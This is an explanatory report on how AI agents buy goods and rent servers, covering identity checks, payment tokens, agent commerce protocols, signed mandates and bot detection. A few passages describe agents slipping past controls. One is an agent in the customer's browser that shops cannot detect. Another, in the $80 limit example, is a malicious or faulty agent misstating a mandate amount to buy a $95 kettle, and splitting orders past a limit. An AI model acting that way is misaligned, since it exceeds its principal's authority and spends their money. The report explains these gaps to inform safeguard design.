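# AI agents as customers: automated buying, renting cloud servers, and the identity checks that limit them

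## What does an agent need in order to buy something?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding a product, comparing sellers and paying for it. The person or company it acts for is its principal. Agents now shop online, pay for digital services and rent computing power, and they do much of this through accounts, cards and sign-up forms designed for people. "Know your customer", or KYC, is the name for the checks a business uses to establish who a customer is, before or while serving them. An agent that tries to buy something faces these checks, and whether it passes depends largely on whose name is on the account.

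Software has placed orders for decades, as when a subscription renews itself. An agent differs from ordinary software, according to South (2025) in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, because it decides what to do as it runs instead of following rules that a programmer wrote in advance. A click on a "buy" button also leaves a clear record of what the customer wanted, whereas an agent may start from a forwarded email or a photographed invoice and have to infer how much its principal (the person or company it acts for) has authorized. The terms "agent" and "principal" neither make the software a legal person nor settle who pays when something goes wrong, as Loosemore (2026) warns senior managers in *Know Your Agent*.

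### A $60 order paid by card

Suppose someone orders a $60 kettle from an online shop and types in the number of a credit card. Besides the buyer and the shop, at least three firms take part. A payment processor handles card payments for the shop. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages and money between banks. The issuing bank is the one that gave the buyer the card. The Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work*, a guide for merchants, gives the order of events:

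1. The shop shows the total, and the buyer enters the card details, sometimes with extra security information.
2. The shop's system sends the amount and the card details to the processor.
3. The processor forwards them over the card network to the issuing bank.
4. The issuing bank checks that the buyer has enough credit, then approves or declines. Its answer returns over the network to the shop.
5. Later, usually once per business day, the shop's system sends its approved orders to the processor in a batch. The processor requests the money over the network, and the issuing bank pays.

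The shop also has a bank, called the acquiring bank. Herbst-Murphy (2013), in *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*, explains that Mastercard contracts with banks and not directly with shops. The acquiring bank brings the shop into the network, and the issuing bank provides the buyer's card and runs the account. On some networks the processor and the card issuer are the same company, so the chain is shorter. Each party deals mainly with its neighbors in the chain and has different information about the purchase.

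The shop has a name, a delivery address, an email address and an order for a kettle, but it normally has seen no document to support the customer's details. The processor receives the amount and the card details, along with the billing address if the shop collected one. Mastercard's *Global Privacy Notice* lists the information its network receives as the card number, the shop's name and location, the date and the total. It adds that Mastercard generally does not need the cardholder's name to process a payment.

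The issuing bank is the party that holds verified identity records on the buyer. When a US bank opens an account, it must follow a written customer identification program (CIP) for collecting and verifying the customer's details. The federal rule, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, requires at least a name, date of birth, address and identification number, which for a US person is a taxpayer number. The bank must then verify the customer's identity, using a document such as a passport or a source such as a consumer reporting agency, until it can reasonably believe that it knows who the customer is. For a credit card, it may get the details from a third party. It keeps the details for five years after the account closes or goes dormant.

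The shop receives none of that file, only the result of a check on a few details. *Card verification checks*, from the large payment processor Stripe, describes the process. Stripe sends the issuing bank any security code, postal code or billing street address the shop collected, and the bank compares only those details with its records. The reply is a short code. Chase's *AVS and card verification codes* groups these codes into full match, partial match, no match and no answer, and leaves the shop to decide whether to accept, review or reject the order.

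The fullest identity check usually happens once, at the bank, perhaps years before the purchase, and sellers rely on it afterwards. This costs little and spares buyers from showing a passport to every shop. But a match with the bank's records establishes only that whoever placed the order had the card details and knew the billing address. Stripe describes the security code as a number that only a cardholder with the physical card should have, but an agent also has it if its principal typed it into a chat window, and the code still matches. Honest buyers can also fail the address check if they have moved house without telling the bank.

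### Renting a server

Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), cloud providers rent out computing, storage and networking on which customers run software of their choice. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards agency, lists self-service as an essential characteristic of any cloud, meaning that a customer can obtain server time automatically, without involving a person at the provider. Ordering a server has therefore been easy to automate from the start, but opening an account is harder because sign-up forms are designed for people.

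AWS, Amazon's cloud business, asks a new customer for an email address, a password, contact details, a payment method and a billing address. In the sign-up guide for its European cloud, AWS tells customers that they cannot proceed until they add a valid payment method. The customer then gives a phone number, receives a code and enters it, and sometimes has to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. In draft documentation for the European cloud, AWS (2025) says it uses the phone number to verify the customer's identity and confirm who owns the account. Activation typically takes minutes.

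"Identity verification" involves much less here than it does at a bank. The standard list doesn't include a date of birth, taxpayer number or passport. Receiving the code shows that somebody controls the phone number, and a valid card suggests that a bank has at some point accepted a customer. For customers with an Indian address, verification relies directly on the bank. According to the AWS draft, AWS charges the payment method 2 rupees as part of the verification and then refunds them. The customer must also supply the card's security code and, depending on the bank, a one-time password.

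Once the account is active, the customer can create an API key. An API (application programming interface) is the set of commands that a service accepts from other software, and an API key is a secret string that lets software use an account without a person logging in. A program with the right key can start ten servers, and the provider meters the usage and bills the payment method on file. The biggest difference from buying the kettle is that a server keeps costing money until someone switches it off, whereas the kettle costs $60 once. The customer is billed for any server started with the key, whether by their own agent or by a thief.

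### An account, a means of payment and a credential

Both purchases required an account, a means of payment, and a credential. An account is the seller's record of who the customer is and what they have ordered. Even a guest checkout creates a rudimentary one. A credential is a secret that shows the seller that a request comes from the account holder or from someone the holder has given access. It is typically a password at the shop and an API key at the cloud provider when software does the ordering.

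A person who gives an agent their passwords and card numbers usually can't limit what the agent does with them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with sharing passwords with outside software. The software has to store the password, usually in readable form, and it gets far broader access than its task requires. The owner can revoke that access only by changing the password, which also shuts out every other program that uses it.

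OAuth, the standard that Hardt's document defines, is the common remedy. It gives software delegated access to an account. Roughly, the software asks for access, and the account holder approves the request after signing in directly with a server that the account provider trusts, so the software never sees the password. The server then issues the software an access token, a string that represents a particular scope and lifetime of access. The software presents the token with each request, and the provider serves the request if the token is valid. In Hardt's example, a printing service uses this process to fetch someone's photos from a photo-sharing site.

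A payment token does a similar job for the card number, by substituting another number for it. Unlike an access token, which gives access to an account, it is used to make a payment. *The What, Why and How of EMV Payment Tokenisation*, from the card industry's technical standards body EMVCo, explains that a token can be restricted to a single merchant, device or type of transaction. The token travels the same route as a card number would, through the acquiring bank and the network to the issuing bank, but it is much less useful to a thief. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry group, reports that Stripe and three card networks (Visa, Mastercard and American Express) now issue agents restricted credentials that keep the card number hidden. Each company designed its own scheme, and no open standard yet works across the networks.

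Restricted credentials limit what an agent can do with an account but reveal much less about who is running the agent. For example, the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way to connect language models to outside tools, has let any program register with a server and obtain credentials. South calls the resulting mass of anonymous programs a critical security flaw. "Know your agent" (KYA) checks establish who runs an agent, for whom it acts and what it may do, and they are much newer than KYC.

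### Who stands behind the agent

The checks that an agent meets depend on whose account it uses, and three situations differ enough to keep apart.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses its principal's own accounts. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes such an agent as a proxy inside the account, with no independent right to be there and only the authority the account holder has given it. The account already satisfies the identity checks, since the bank has identified the principal, the billing address matches, and the phone that receives the verification code belongs to the principal. The agent's difficulty is with defenses against software. AAIF describes a user who has to step in whenever her agent tries to restock the groceries, because website operators have spent years learning to block bots. These defenses don't always work, though. Loosemore points out that an agent working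 in the customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer, and advises businesses to treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human acted.

Some banks have begun to object to outside AI agents accessing customer accounts. JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon said at the bank's earnings discussion on October 13, 2026, that unrestricted access by outside agents would put both clients and the bank at unacceptable risk, according to *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026). *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes restrictions at major US banks more generally.

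JPMorgan blocks purchases by AI agents whose users have given them a card number, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), a trade-press report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Agents already shop with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Stripe supplies a one-time virtual card for agent purchases, but merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept. For now, whether an agent's purchase succeeds may depend on which bank issued the card.

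A company can give an agent its own limited account instead of lending it a person's card. In August 2026, Mercury, a financial technology firm, introduced cards that give agents their own payment credentials (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*, 2026). Corpay, a business payments firm, had launched a similar product in July. It lets agents that a company has approved create virtual cards for purchasing, travel or advertising, within the company's existing payment controls (Bacudo, *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments*, 2026).

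When an agent buys through a company's account, the identity check falls on the company. A US bank opening an account for a business asks for its name, address and taxpayer number, and may verify them with documents such as certified articles of incorporation. The agent has no identity file of its own, but it does have a spending limit, which the payment firm, wallet or provider enforces however the agent behaves. This is a firmer safeguard than telling the agent to be frugal, but it doesn't control what the agent buys. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) notes that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. For example, if a card's only restriction is a $500 cap, the agent can still use it to place a $400 order for something the company never wanted.

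Buying is hardest for an agent with no principal, meaning that no person or company told it to buy or answers for what it buys. Unlike other agents, it must face the bank's identity check itself. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance for US bank examiners, defines a customer as a person who opens a new account. When an agent opens an account on behalf of another person, the bank must identify that other person (the guidance was presumably written for human and corporate representatives). When an individual opens one for a body that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, the bank must identify the individual. The bank must identify a person in every case, and software that acts for nobody has no birth date or taxpayer number to give. It therefore has no ordinary way to get a bank account or a card, or to pay a cloud provider that insists on a card.

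Technical standards restrict agents less than banking rules do. OAuth, as Hardt specifies it, includes a mode for software that acts on its own behalf. An agent can also pay without a card by using stablecoins, digital tokens on a blockchain meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. AAIF describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, in which a service responds to a request with a demand for payment, the agent returns proof that it has paid in stablecoins, and the service delivers. No issuing bank takes part in the sale, so the seller cannot rely on a bank's records about the buyer.

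## How does an agent buy goods from an online shop?

An agent can order the $60 kettle by operating the shop's ordinary website in a browser, reading the pages and clicking the buttons as a person would. It can also exchange structured messages with an interface that the shop provides for agents. A browser agent can in principle buy from any shop on the web, but many shops try to block such agents. An interface avoids most of this blocking, but only some shops provide one, and a person often still has to finish the order.

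### Using the shop's website

In a browser agent, software sends the AI model a screenshot of the page, the code behind it, or both. The model chooses an action, such as typing "kettle" into the search box, and the software performs it and sends back the changed page. The agent repeats these steps to compare kettles, put one in the cart, enter an address, choose a delivery option and fill in the payment form, until it reaches the button that places the order. The shop needs no new technology for this. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, part of its guidance for merchants, describes agents at Levels 1 and 2 as working with a shop's existing web pages, and introduces dedicated interfaces only at Level 3.

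ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026, seems to suit this kind of purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as a way for agents to pay through businesses' existing systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes the steps. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network then issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, the details an ordinary payment form requires. OpenAI expects users to eventually let agents make purchases without approving each one, within limits on spending, categories or periods.

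### How shops detect software

Shops try to keep bots out because resellers use them to buy up scarce stock, competitors use them to copy prices, and thieves use them to test stolen card numbers on small orders. Shops check for signs of automation at several points during a visit.

The most visible check is the CAPTCHA. A shop may show one to every visitor at a sensitive step, or only to visitors who look suspicious. AAIF calls CAPTCHAs the clearest example of the barrier shopping agents face, because a website cannot reliably distinguish an authorized agent from a bot scraping the inventory or committing fraud.

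Other checks run without the customer noticing. Some use device signals, such as the visitor's internet address, the type and version of the browser, and any cookies left from earlier visits. An agent hosted by an AI company typically runs in a data center, and its visits stand out because most people shop from a home or mobile connection. Browsers controlled by automation software also normally set a flag that web pages can read. Other checks use behavior signals, such as how the pointer moves, how fast text is entered into a form, and whether the visitor lingers on the product page before paying. A shop, or a security firm working for it, usually combines many of these signals into a score, because it would misjudge many honest customers if it relied on only one.

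A login challenge protects the customer's account more than the shop's stock. When someone signs in from an unfamiliar device or place, the shop sends a code to the phone number or email address on file. An agent in a hosted browser often looks like a new device in a new place, so the purchase stalls until the customer supplies the code.

An order can also fail after the agent places it. Constantin reports that OpenAI warns that risk systems may flag an agent's legitimate purchase as fraud, which leads to a declined payment or a canceled order. Some websites may block agents unintentionally. OpenAI has published a playbook for businesses on letting ChatGPT agents through their firewalls and is working with the fraud-detection firms Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd.

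All these defenses check whether software is operating the browser, and treat that as a sign that the visitor means harm. This was reasonable when nearly all honest shoppers were people. Now some honest customers send software, and the defenses may block it. Some of that software is also very hard to spot, so a harmful visitor using it may get through.

An agent that runs in the customer's own browser, as an extension or a built-in feature, is the hardest kind for a shop to detect. Its orders come from the customer's usual device and connection, with cookies from earlier visits, and often from an account where the customer is already signed in. The shop doesn't challenge the login because nothing about it is new. The agent may still behave differently from the customer, but that is weak evidence, since people also paste in addresses and browsers fill in forms automatically. A shop can therefore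 easily block an agent that openly runs on an AI company's servers but never notice one on a customer's laptop. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that runs in the customer's browser. One proposed remedy is for agents to identify themselves by signing their web requests.

### An order through the Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. It is an open standard for the messages that an agent and a shop exchange during a purchase. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now lists Meta as a third builder and gives April 17, 2026 as the date of the latest version. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Getting started for Sellers* follows a sample order that happens to contain $60 of goods, like the kettle. Later versions have changed the format of some messages and added features, which SumUp's *Go SDK for the Agentic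 Commerce Protocol* (2026), a programming toolkit from a payments company, implements. Put together, an order goes like this:

1. **Discovery.** The shop sends its product data to a feed that the assistant's operator hosts, and updates it product by product. It can also publish a file at a standard address on its own site for agents to find.
2. **Cart.** The agent can assemble a cart on the shop's server before starting a checkout.
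3. **Checkout.** The agent sends the item numbers, the quantities, and the buyer's name, email and delivery address. The shop replies with the price ($60.00), the tax ($5.40), the shipping options, and a message asking the agent to select one. The agent picks standard shipping, and the shop recalculates the total as $70.85 and marks the session as ready for payment.
4. **Payment.** The agent sends a payment token. The shop charges it through its own payment processor and creates the order in its own system.
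5. **Order.** The shop returns an order number and a link. Afterwards it sends the agent updates on confirmation, delivery and any refund.

In ChatGPT, step 4 happens when the customer clicks "Buy", according to OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*. OpenAI bases the token's maximum charge on what the customer has selected.

The shop calculates every amount, so the agent never has to work out a total from a web page. Requests that change something, such as completing a checkout, must carry a unique key. If the connection drops and the agent sends the request again with the same key, the shop can recognize the duplicate and avoid selling a second kettle. A browser agent that loses its connection just after pressing "place order" lacks this protection and has to look for a confirmation email or check the order history.

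The shop remains the merchant of record, the company that makes the sale, takes the payment, and is responsible for refunds and disputes. OpenAI's *Key concepts* states that OpenAI is not the merchant of record. The shop also decides which agents to accept, according to the Agentic Commerce Protocol site, and each AI platform decides which shops to admit.

### The Universal Commerce Protocol

Google and the e-commerce company Shopify developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with retailers including Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. UCP's *Announcements* (2026) page dates the first release to January 11, 2026 and the current one to August 25. ACP and UCP are only partly rivals. Stripe, which co-wrote ACP, joined UCP's governing council in April, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have seats on UCP's technical council.

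Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, each shop publishes a profile at a fixed address on its site, listing the functions it supports, such as catalog search, carts or checkout. The agent's operator also publishes a profile and includes a link to it in every request. The shop's server compares the two and selects the functions both sides support, in the newest version they share. The operator can approach any shop without registering first, though the protocol lets shops set up closer arrangements with platforms they know. The agent can then search the catalog, build a cart, and link the customer's existing shop account through OAuth so that loyalty benefits still apply.

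The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* covers in detail what happens when an agent gets stuck. The shop reports each problem and who can fix it. If a phone number has the wrong format, the agent corrects it and tries again. If the buyer has to choose a delivery window but the interface can't collect that choice, the shop links to its own checkout page, ideally with the order intact, so the buyer can continue there. The buyer can also be sent to that page to approve a complete order, for example if the shop requires extra verification for orders above $500.

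Even when nothing is wrong, the agent is not normally allowed to place the order itself. It has to hand over to a trusted, deterministic screen, generated by ordinary program code rather than a language model, where the user reviews the details and confirms. The exception is when the agent's operator and the shop both support signed mandates, which record in advance what the user has allowed.

Some of the other rules deal with small misunderstandings that could cause serious problems. If an agent asks for 2.75 pounds of fasteners from a supplier that sells them by the kilogram, the supplier must either convert the order to 1.25 kilograms and attach a warning, or reject the request and name the correct unit. If a product carries an allergen notice that the shop has marked for mandatory display, the assistant must keep the notice visible next to the product or, if it can't, send the buyer to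 the shop's own page.

After the purchase, the shop must send a confirmation email, and it can report shipping, delivery and returns to the agent. In one sample order in the documentation, a $265.50 suitcase arrives at the buyer's front door, and the shop refunds it in full the next day because it is defective. As with ACP, the shop is the merchant of record and keeps the financial liability and the relationship with the customer.

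### Why OpenAI retreated from Instant Checkout

ACP was first used for Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT without visiting the shop's website. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) describes how buyers confirmed their shipping details and paid the merchant, who handled delivery, returns and customer support. Instant Checkout launched in September 2025 with US-based Etsy sellers, and Fortune (2025) reported at the time that more than a million Shopify merchants would soon follow.

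Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, said at an investor conference on March 3, 2026, that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. OpenAI quietly removed ChatGPT's Instant Checkout feature the next day, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Also on March 4, Walmart executive Daniel Danker called Instant Checkout "a very temporary moment in time", Retail Insight Network reports.

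According to TechInformed, OpenAI itself said on March 24 that the first version had not offered the flexibility it wanted, so it would let merchants use their own checkouts and concentrate on helping people find products. This explanation is partly plausible, because carts with more than one item, a basic feature of almost any shop's website, were still only planned at launch.

Shoppers may not have wanted it much either. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* cites a March 2026 survey of adults in the US, UK and Canada who regularly use AI answer engines. Completing a purchase was their least common use, while researching products was among the top two. But people are unlikely to get used to buying where few shops sell, so the survey doesn't show whether weak demand kept merchants away or a lack of merchants kept demand weak. Finkelstein's figure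 covered other AI tools as well as ChatGPT, which suggests the problem went beyond OpenAI's design.

ACP is still in use, but in a smaller role. The Keyword lists seven large retailers that joined ChatGPT through it: Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair. Their products appear in the chat, and buyers pay on the retailer's own site. Shopify's merchants moved to a similar arrangement, in which the shop's page opens in a browser inside the ChatGPT mobile app or, on the web, in a separate tab.

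### Where agents can complete a purchase now

ChatGPT offers several ways to buy goods, and most of them end on the shop's website. As of March 2026, Instacart was the only retailer whose ChatGPT app supported direct checkout, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026). Forrester found that most merchants with ChatGPT apps redirect customers to their own sites. In May, Instant Checkout was still available to approved partners, according to OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI recommends an external checkout for physical goods and is privately testing a payment screen inside the chat with selected marketplaces, according to *ChatGPT checkout API*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI. The newest option, ChatGPT Wallet, is for now limited to adult Pro subscribers in the US with eligible cards.

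Google's assistant, Gemini, can take some orders itself. Salesforce's *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Integration* says that customers of shops running on Salesforce's software can complete purchases without leaving Gemini. Other suppliers support only part of the purchase. On November 3, 2026, commercetools' *Release Notes* (2026) announced that agents on Google's services could create and manage carts in its customers' shops before checkout. In China, Alibaba's Qwen app supports shopping, and the payment company Alipay has its own protocol for agents.

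Shopify gives agents the most access, at least on paper. In June 2026 it made its tools for agent purchases available to every developer, and its storefronts now support the August version of UCP. Shopify's *Checkout MCP* lets an agent create and manage a checkout, or refer the buyer to the shop's site to pay. An agent can't tell beforehand whether a shop will let it complete the order. In a post on Shopify's developer forum, *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, one developer reports that a valid request to complete an order returned an error saying the checkout was ineligible, with a link to the shop's site. The developer compared several shops' profiles and found nothing to show which would allow an agent to finish. This is only one report, but it fits the protocol's design, which lets a shop require the buyer's review for its own policy reasons.

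Some large sellers refuse agents. United Airlines said on November 11, 2026 that it would block them from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, as Constantin notes. Amazon sits on UCP's technical council, but that evidently doesn't commit it to letting other companies' agents use its checkout.

### Reach, reliability and control

An agent can reach more shops through a browser, since nearly every online shop has a website and few have an agent interface. But a CAPTCHA, a login challenge or a fraud filter can stop the agent at any of these websites. Shopify is making agent interfaces more common by building UCP into the software its merchants already use, so that they don't each have to write one. The routes also overlap, since an order that starts through UCP may finish on the shop's own checkout page. Shopify lets an assistant display that page inside the assistant's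 app.

Interfaces should be more reliable for the purchases they cover, because the agent receives exact totals, named errors and a definite order status, and it doesn't break when the shop redesigns its pages. But they aren't necessarily secure. AAIF cites research from July 2026 that found 33 protocol vulnerabilities across three agent-commerce platforms. The attacks exploited weak verification in the payment process and worked regardless of which AI model the agent used.

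Sellers probably care most about control, and neither route gives them all of it. On its website, a shop decides how the product looks, what else to recommend and how the checkout works, but it may not know that its customer is an agent, or whose agent it is. According to *Agentic commerce*, from the payment firm Checkout.com, an interface lets merchants and payment firms check which agent started a purchase, what permissions it had and whether it stayed within them, where they once relied on signals from the browser alone. But the shop then gives up part of its storefront to somebody else's assistant. Merchants who used Instant Checkout also had to give up control of the checkout, which most of the arrangements that have replaced it give back.

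## How can an agent show who sent it and what it may spend?

When an agent places an order, the shop may want to know who runs the agent, whom it acts for, and whether it has permission to make this purchase. *'Know your agent': Banks face a new compliance challenge* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Zhuoqun Bian, president of the Chinese firm Ant Digital Technologies, asked similar questions at a forum in September 2026: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" Answering one of these questions rarely answers the others. OpenAI can confirm that a request comes from one of its agents without telling the shop anything about the customer. A bank can recognize the customer's card without knowing that an agent is using it. A shop that knows both the operator and the customer still can't tell from this whether the customer wanted a $60 kettle.

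### Mandates

A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a principal has allowed an agent to buy. The signer produces the signature with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the record since.

Google built mandates into its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it announced in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The first version had an intent mandate for what the customer asked for, a cart mandate for the final basket, and a payment mandate. Articles from that period use these names, but the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has only two types. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to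 the shop, while the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the firms that handle the payment. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains how the Universal Commerce Protocol carries them.

Either type can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for an order that doesn't exist yet, and a closed mandate authorizes one finished order. A customer who is present sees the finished order and approves the closed mandates. A customer who wants the agent to wait for a price drop approves open mandates and leaves. When the agent finds an order that meets the conditions, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones. Each open mandate contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copied the mandate couldn't use it without the agent's private key.

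Version 0.2 of AP2 mainly added support for purchases made while the customer is absent. Google released it while donating AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on April 28 that two of the group's committees are developing the standard. They are also working from Verifiable Intent, a related system from Mastercard and Google that links the customer's identity, the instructions to the agent and the outcome of the purchase.

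The agent drafts the mandates, but it must not control the screen on which the customer approves them. AP2 calls this screen a trusted surface and, like the Universal Commerce Protocol, requires ordinary program code to generate it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also requires that, before an unattended purchase, the agent repeat back what it thinks it should buy and the customer confirm with a check such as a fingerprint. Every firm that later verifies a mandate must also use ordinary code to do so. One reason for this kind of caution, given in an April 2026 International Monetary Fund note that Gordon cites, is that an agent can give different answers to the same prompt, while payment systems have to return the same answer every time.

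AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to establish that the customer approved the agent's purchase. In the first, an outside issuer gives the customer a digital credential, for example one tied to a payment card, and the customer uses it to sign. The shop trusts the issuer, so it needs no relationship with the company behind the agent, and one credential works with many agents. In the second, the company that provides the agent shows the approval screen and signs with its own key. This is simpler, but every shop has to decide which companies to trust, because it has no evidence beyond the company's statement that the customer agreed. The company must also keep the key where the agent cannot reach it.

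### Payment tokens and virtual cards

A mandate only records permission, so the agent still needs something to pay with. A payment token can enforce part of the permission, with or without a signed mandate.

Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes one such token, the Shared Payment Token, which is still in private preview. The agent's operator keeps the customer's payment method in its own Stripe account and uses it to issue a token to one seller's Stripe account. The token has a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The example in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* allows $10 and expires one day after it is created. The seller never receives the full card number. According to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*, the seller sees the card's brand and last four digits, the token's limits and some details about the agent.

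These limits apply only to payments made with the token. According to documentation from Lago, a billing software company, a payment fails if its token is invalid, expired or used up. But if there is no token, Lago's software looks for another payment method, so a customer with a card on file with the seller could still pay for an order that a token would have blocked.

Mastercard and Visa issue tokens at the card-network level. Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce* describes the usual sequence. The customer signs in to the agent's platform and authorizes payment, the platform obtains a one-time or limited-use token, the agent submits the token at checkout, and the shop's payment processor converts it back into card details. Stripe can request these tokens too. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* quotes Stripe as saying that the network token reflects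 the customer's intent and works across many sellers. A network token suits an agent that has to compare shops before choosing one, whereas a Shared Payment Token requires the operator to know the seller first.

A single-use virtual card is older and simpler. The card issuer creates a separate number linked to an existing account, usually with a maximum amount, and declines further purchases after the first. The agent types the number into the shop's ordinary payment form, so the shop needs no new technology. If the agent leaks the number after the purchase, a thief can do little with it. However, the seller learns nothing about the agent or its instructions. Also, if a shop ships an order in two parcels and charges for each, the second charge may fail.

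### An $80 limit and two orders

Suppose a principal wants a particular kettle and lets an agent spend up to $80 on it, at one shop, until the end of Friday. Under AP2, the agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the shop, the kettle's product number and a quantity of one. The payment mandate uses fields from AP2's *Payment Mandate* to make the shop the only allowed payee, set a maximum of 8,000 US cents, and make Friday the last payment date. It also contains a hash of the checkout mandate, which is a short string computed from the mandate's text. Changing the text changes the hash, so nobody can pair the payment mandate with different goods without being detected. Both mandates expire on Friday night. The principal reads the conditions, approves them with a fingerprint and leaves.

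On Wednesday the agent finds the kettle for $60, including tax and delivery, which both count toward the limit. The shop sends a signed checkout with the total, and the agent signs closed mandates for it. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds the customer's payment details. If its checks succeed, the provider returns a token for this purchase. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which runs its own checks before requesting payment.

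Now suppose that the shop has raised the total for the same kettle to $95. The agent tries to buy it anyway.

| Who checks | What they compare | $60 order | $95 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | Signatures, payee, amount, currency, payment date and expiry | 6,000 cents is within the limit, so the provider issues a token | 9,500 cents exceeds the limit, so the provider refuses |
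| Shop | Signatures and expiry, the hash of its own checkout, allowed shop, product and quantity | Everything matches, so the shop requests payment | Everything would match, but the shop has no token to charge |
| Shop's payment processor | Whether the token belongs to this checkout | It does, so the processor sends the payment on | Nothing to process |
| Issuing bank | The card and the available credit, as in any card purchase | The bank approves | The bank receives no request |

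The firms on the payment side, not the shop, have to enforce the $80 limit, because AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines conditions for the allowed shops and products but none for the price. For the $95 order, the credential provider sends the agent a receipt with an error. If the mandate plainly doesn't approve the order, AP2 treats the refusal as final, so the agent would have to ask its principal for permission to spend $95. If the provider can't evaluate one of the conditions, it can send a different error and have the customer decide.

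A malicious or faulty agent might put $60 in the closed payment mandate while buying the $95 kettle. The credential provider receives a hash of the checkout but may not see its contents, so it could approve the $60 and issue a token. The payment processor must verify that the token matches the checkout and should then reject the order, but this safeguard fails if the processor skips the check. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* allows a small shop to leave all its own checks to the same processor.

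A Shared Payment Token could enforce the same limit more simply. The operator would issue it to the one shop with an $80 maximum and a Friday night expiry, so it wouldn't cover a $95 charge. But the token doesn't limit which products the agent can buy. It would allow a $60 toaster from the same shop, which the shop would have to reject under AP2. A virtual card with an $80 maximum would also block the $95 charge but would generally allow the toaster.

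Several orders can together exceed the $80 limit because the amount range in a payment mandate applies to each order separately. Two $60 orders would each pass, even though together they cost $120. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt, but this rule binds the agent's own software. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping orders, but the specification does not require them to. For repeat purchases, the protocol has a separate budget condition with a running total, which someone has to track. A cautious provider would probably treat a one-time mandate as used after the first successful payment.

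Confusing cents with dollars could also make a spending limit fail. AP2 defines the maximum in cents, but one example in its documentation gives a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. An $80 limit entered as 80 would mean 80 cents and block almost every purchase. Software that read the correct entry, 8,000, as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times what its principal intended.

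The issuing bank's row in the table is the shortest because card messages don't routinely carry the customer's instructions. The standards body EMVCo has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the customer authorized. A bank could then decline a purchase its customer hadn't authorized, even if the shop and the credential provider had missed it.

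### Signed web requests

A mandate can show that an agent has permission to buy, but a shop's bot defenses may block the agent before it can present one. Web Bot Auth lets an agent identify itself from its first request. The operator generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one. The agent signs its web requests with the private key, and the website checks the signature against the public key. If the signature is valid and the operator is on the site's approved list, the site can let the agent in without a CAPTCHA.

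A signature is much stronger evidence of identity than the label that software has traditionally used to identify itself to websites. Any bot can write another company's name in that label, but it would have to steal the company's private key to forge its signature. Mastercard reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, now has a working group on Web Bot Auth, and that Cloudflare, GoDaddy, Google and AWS support it.

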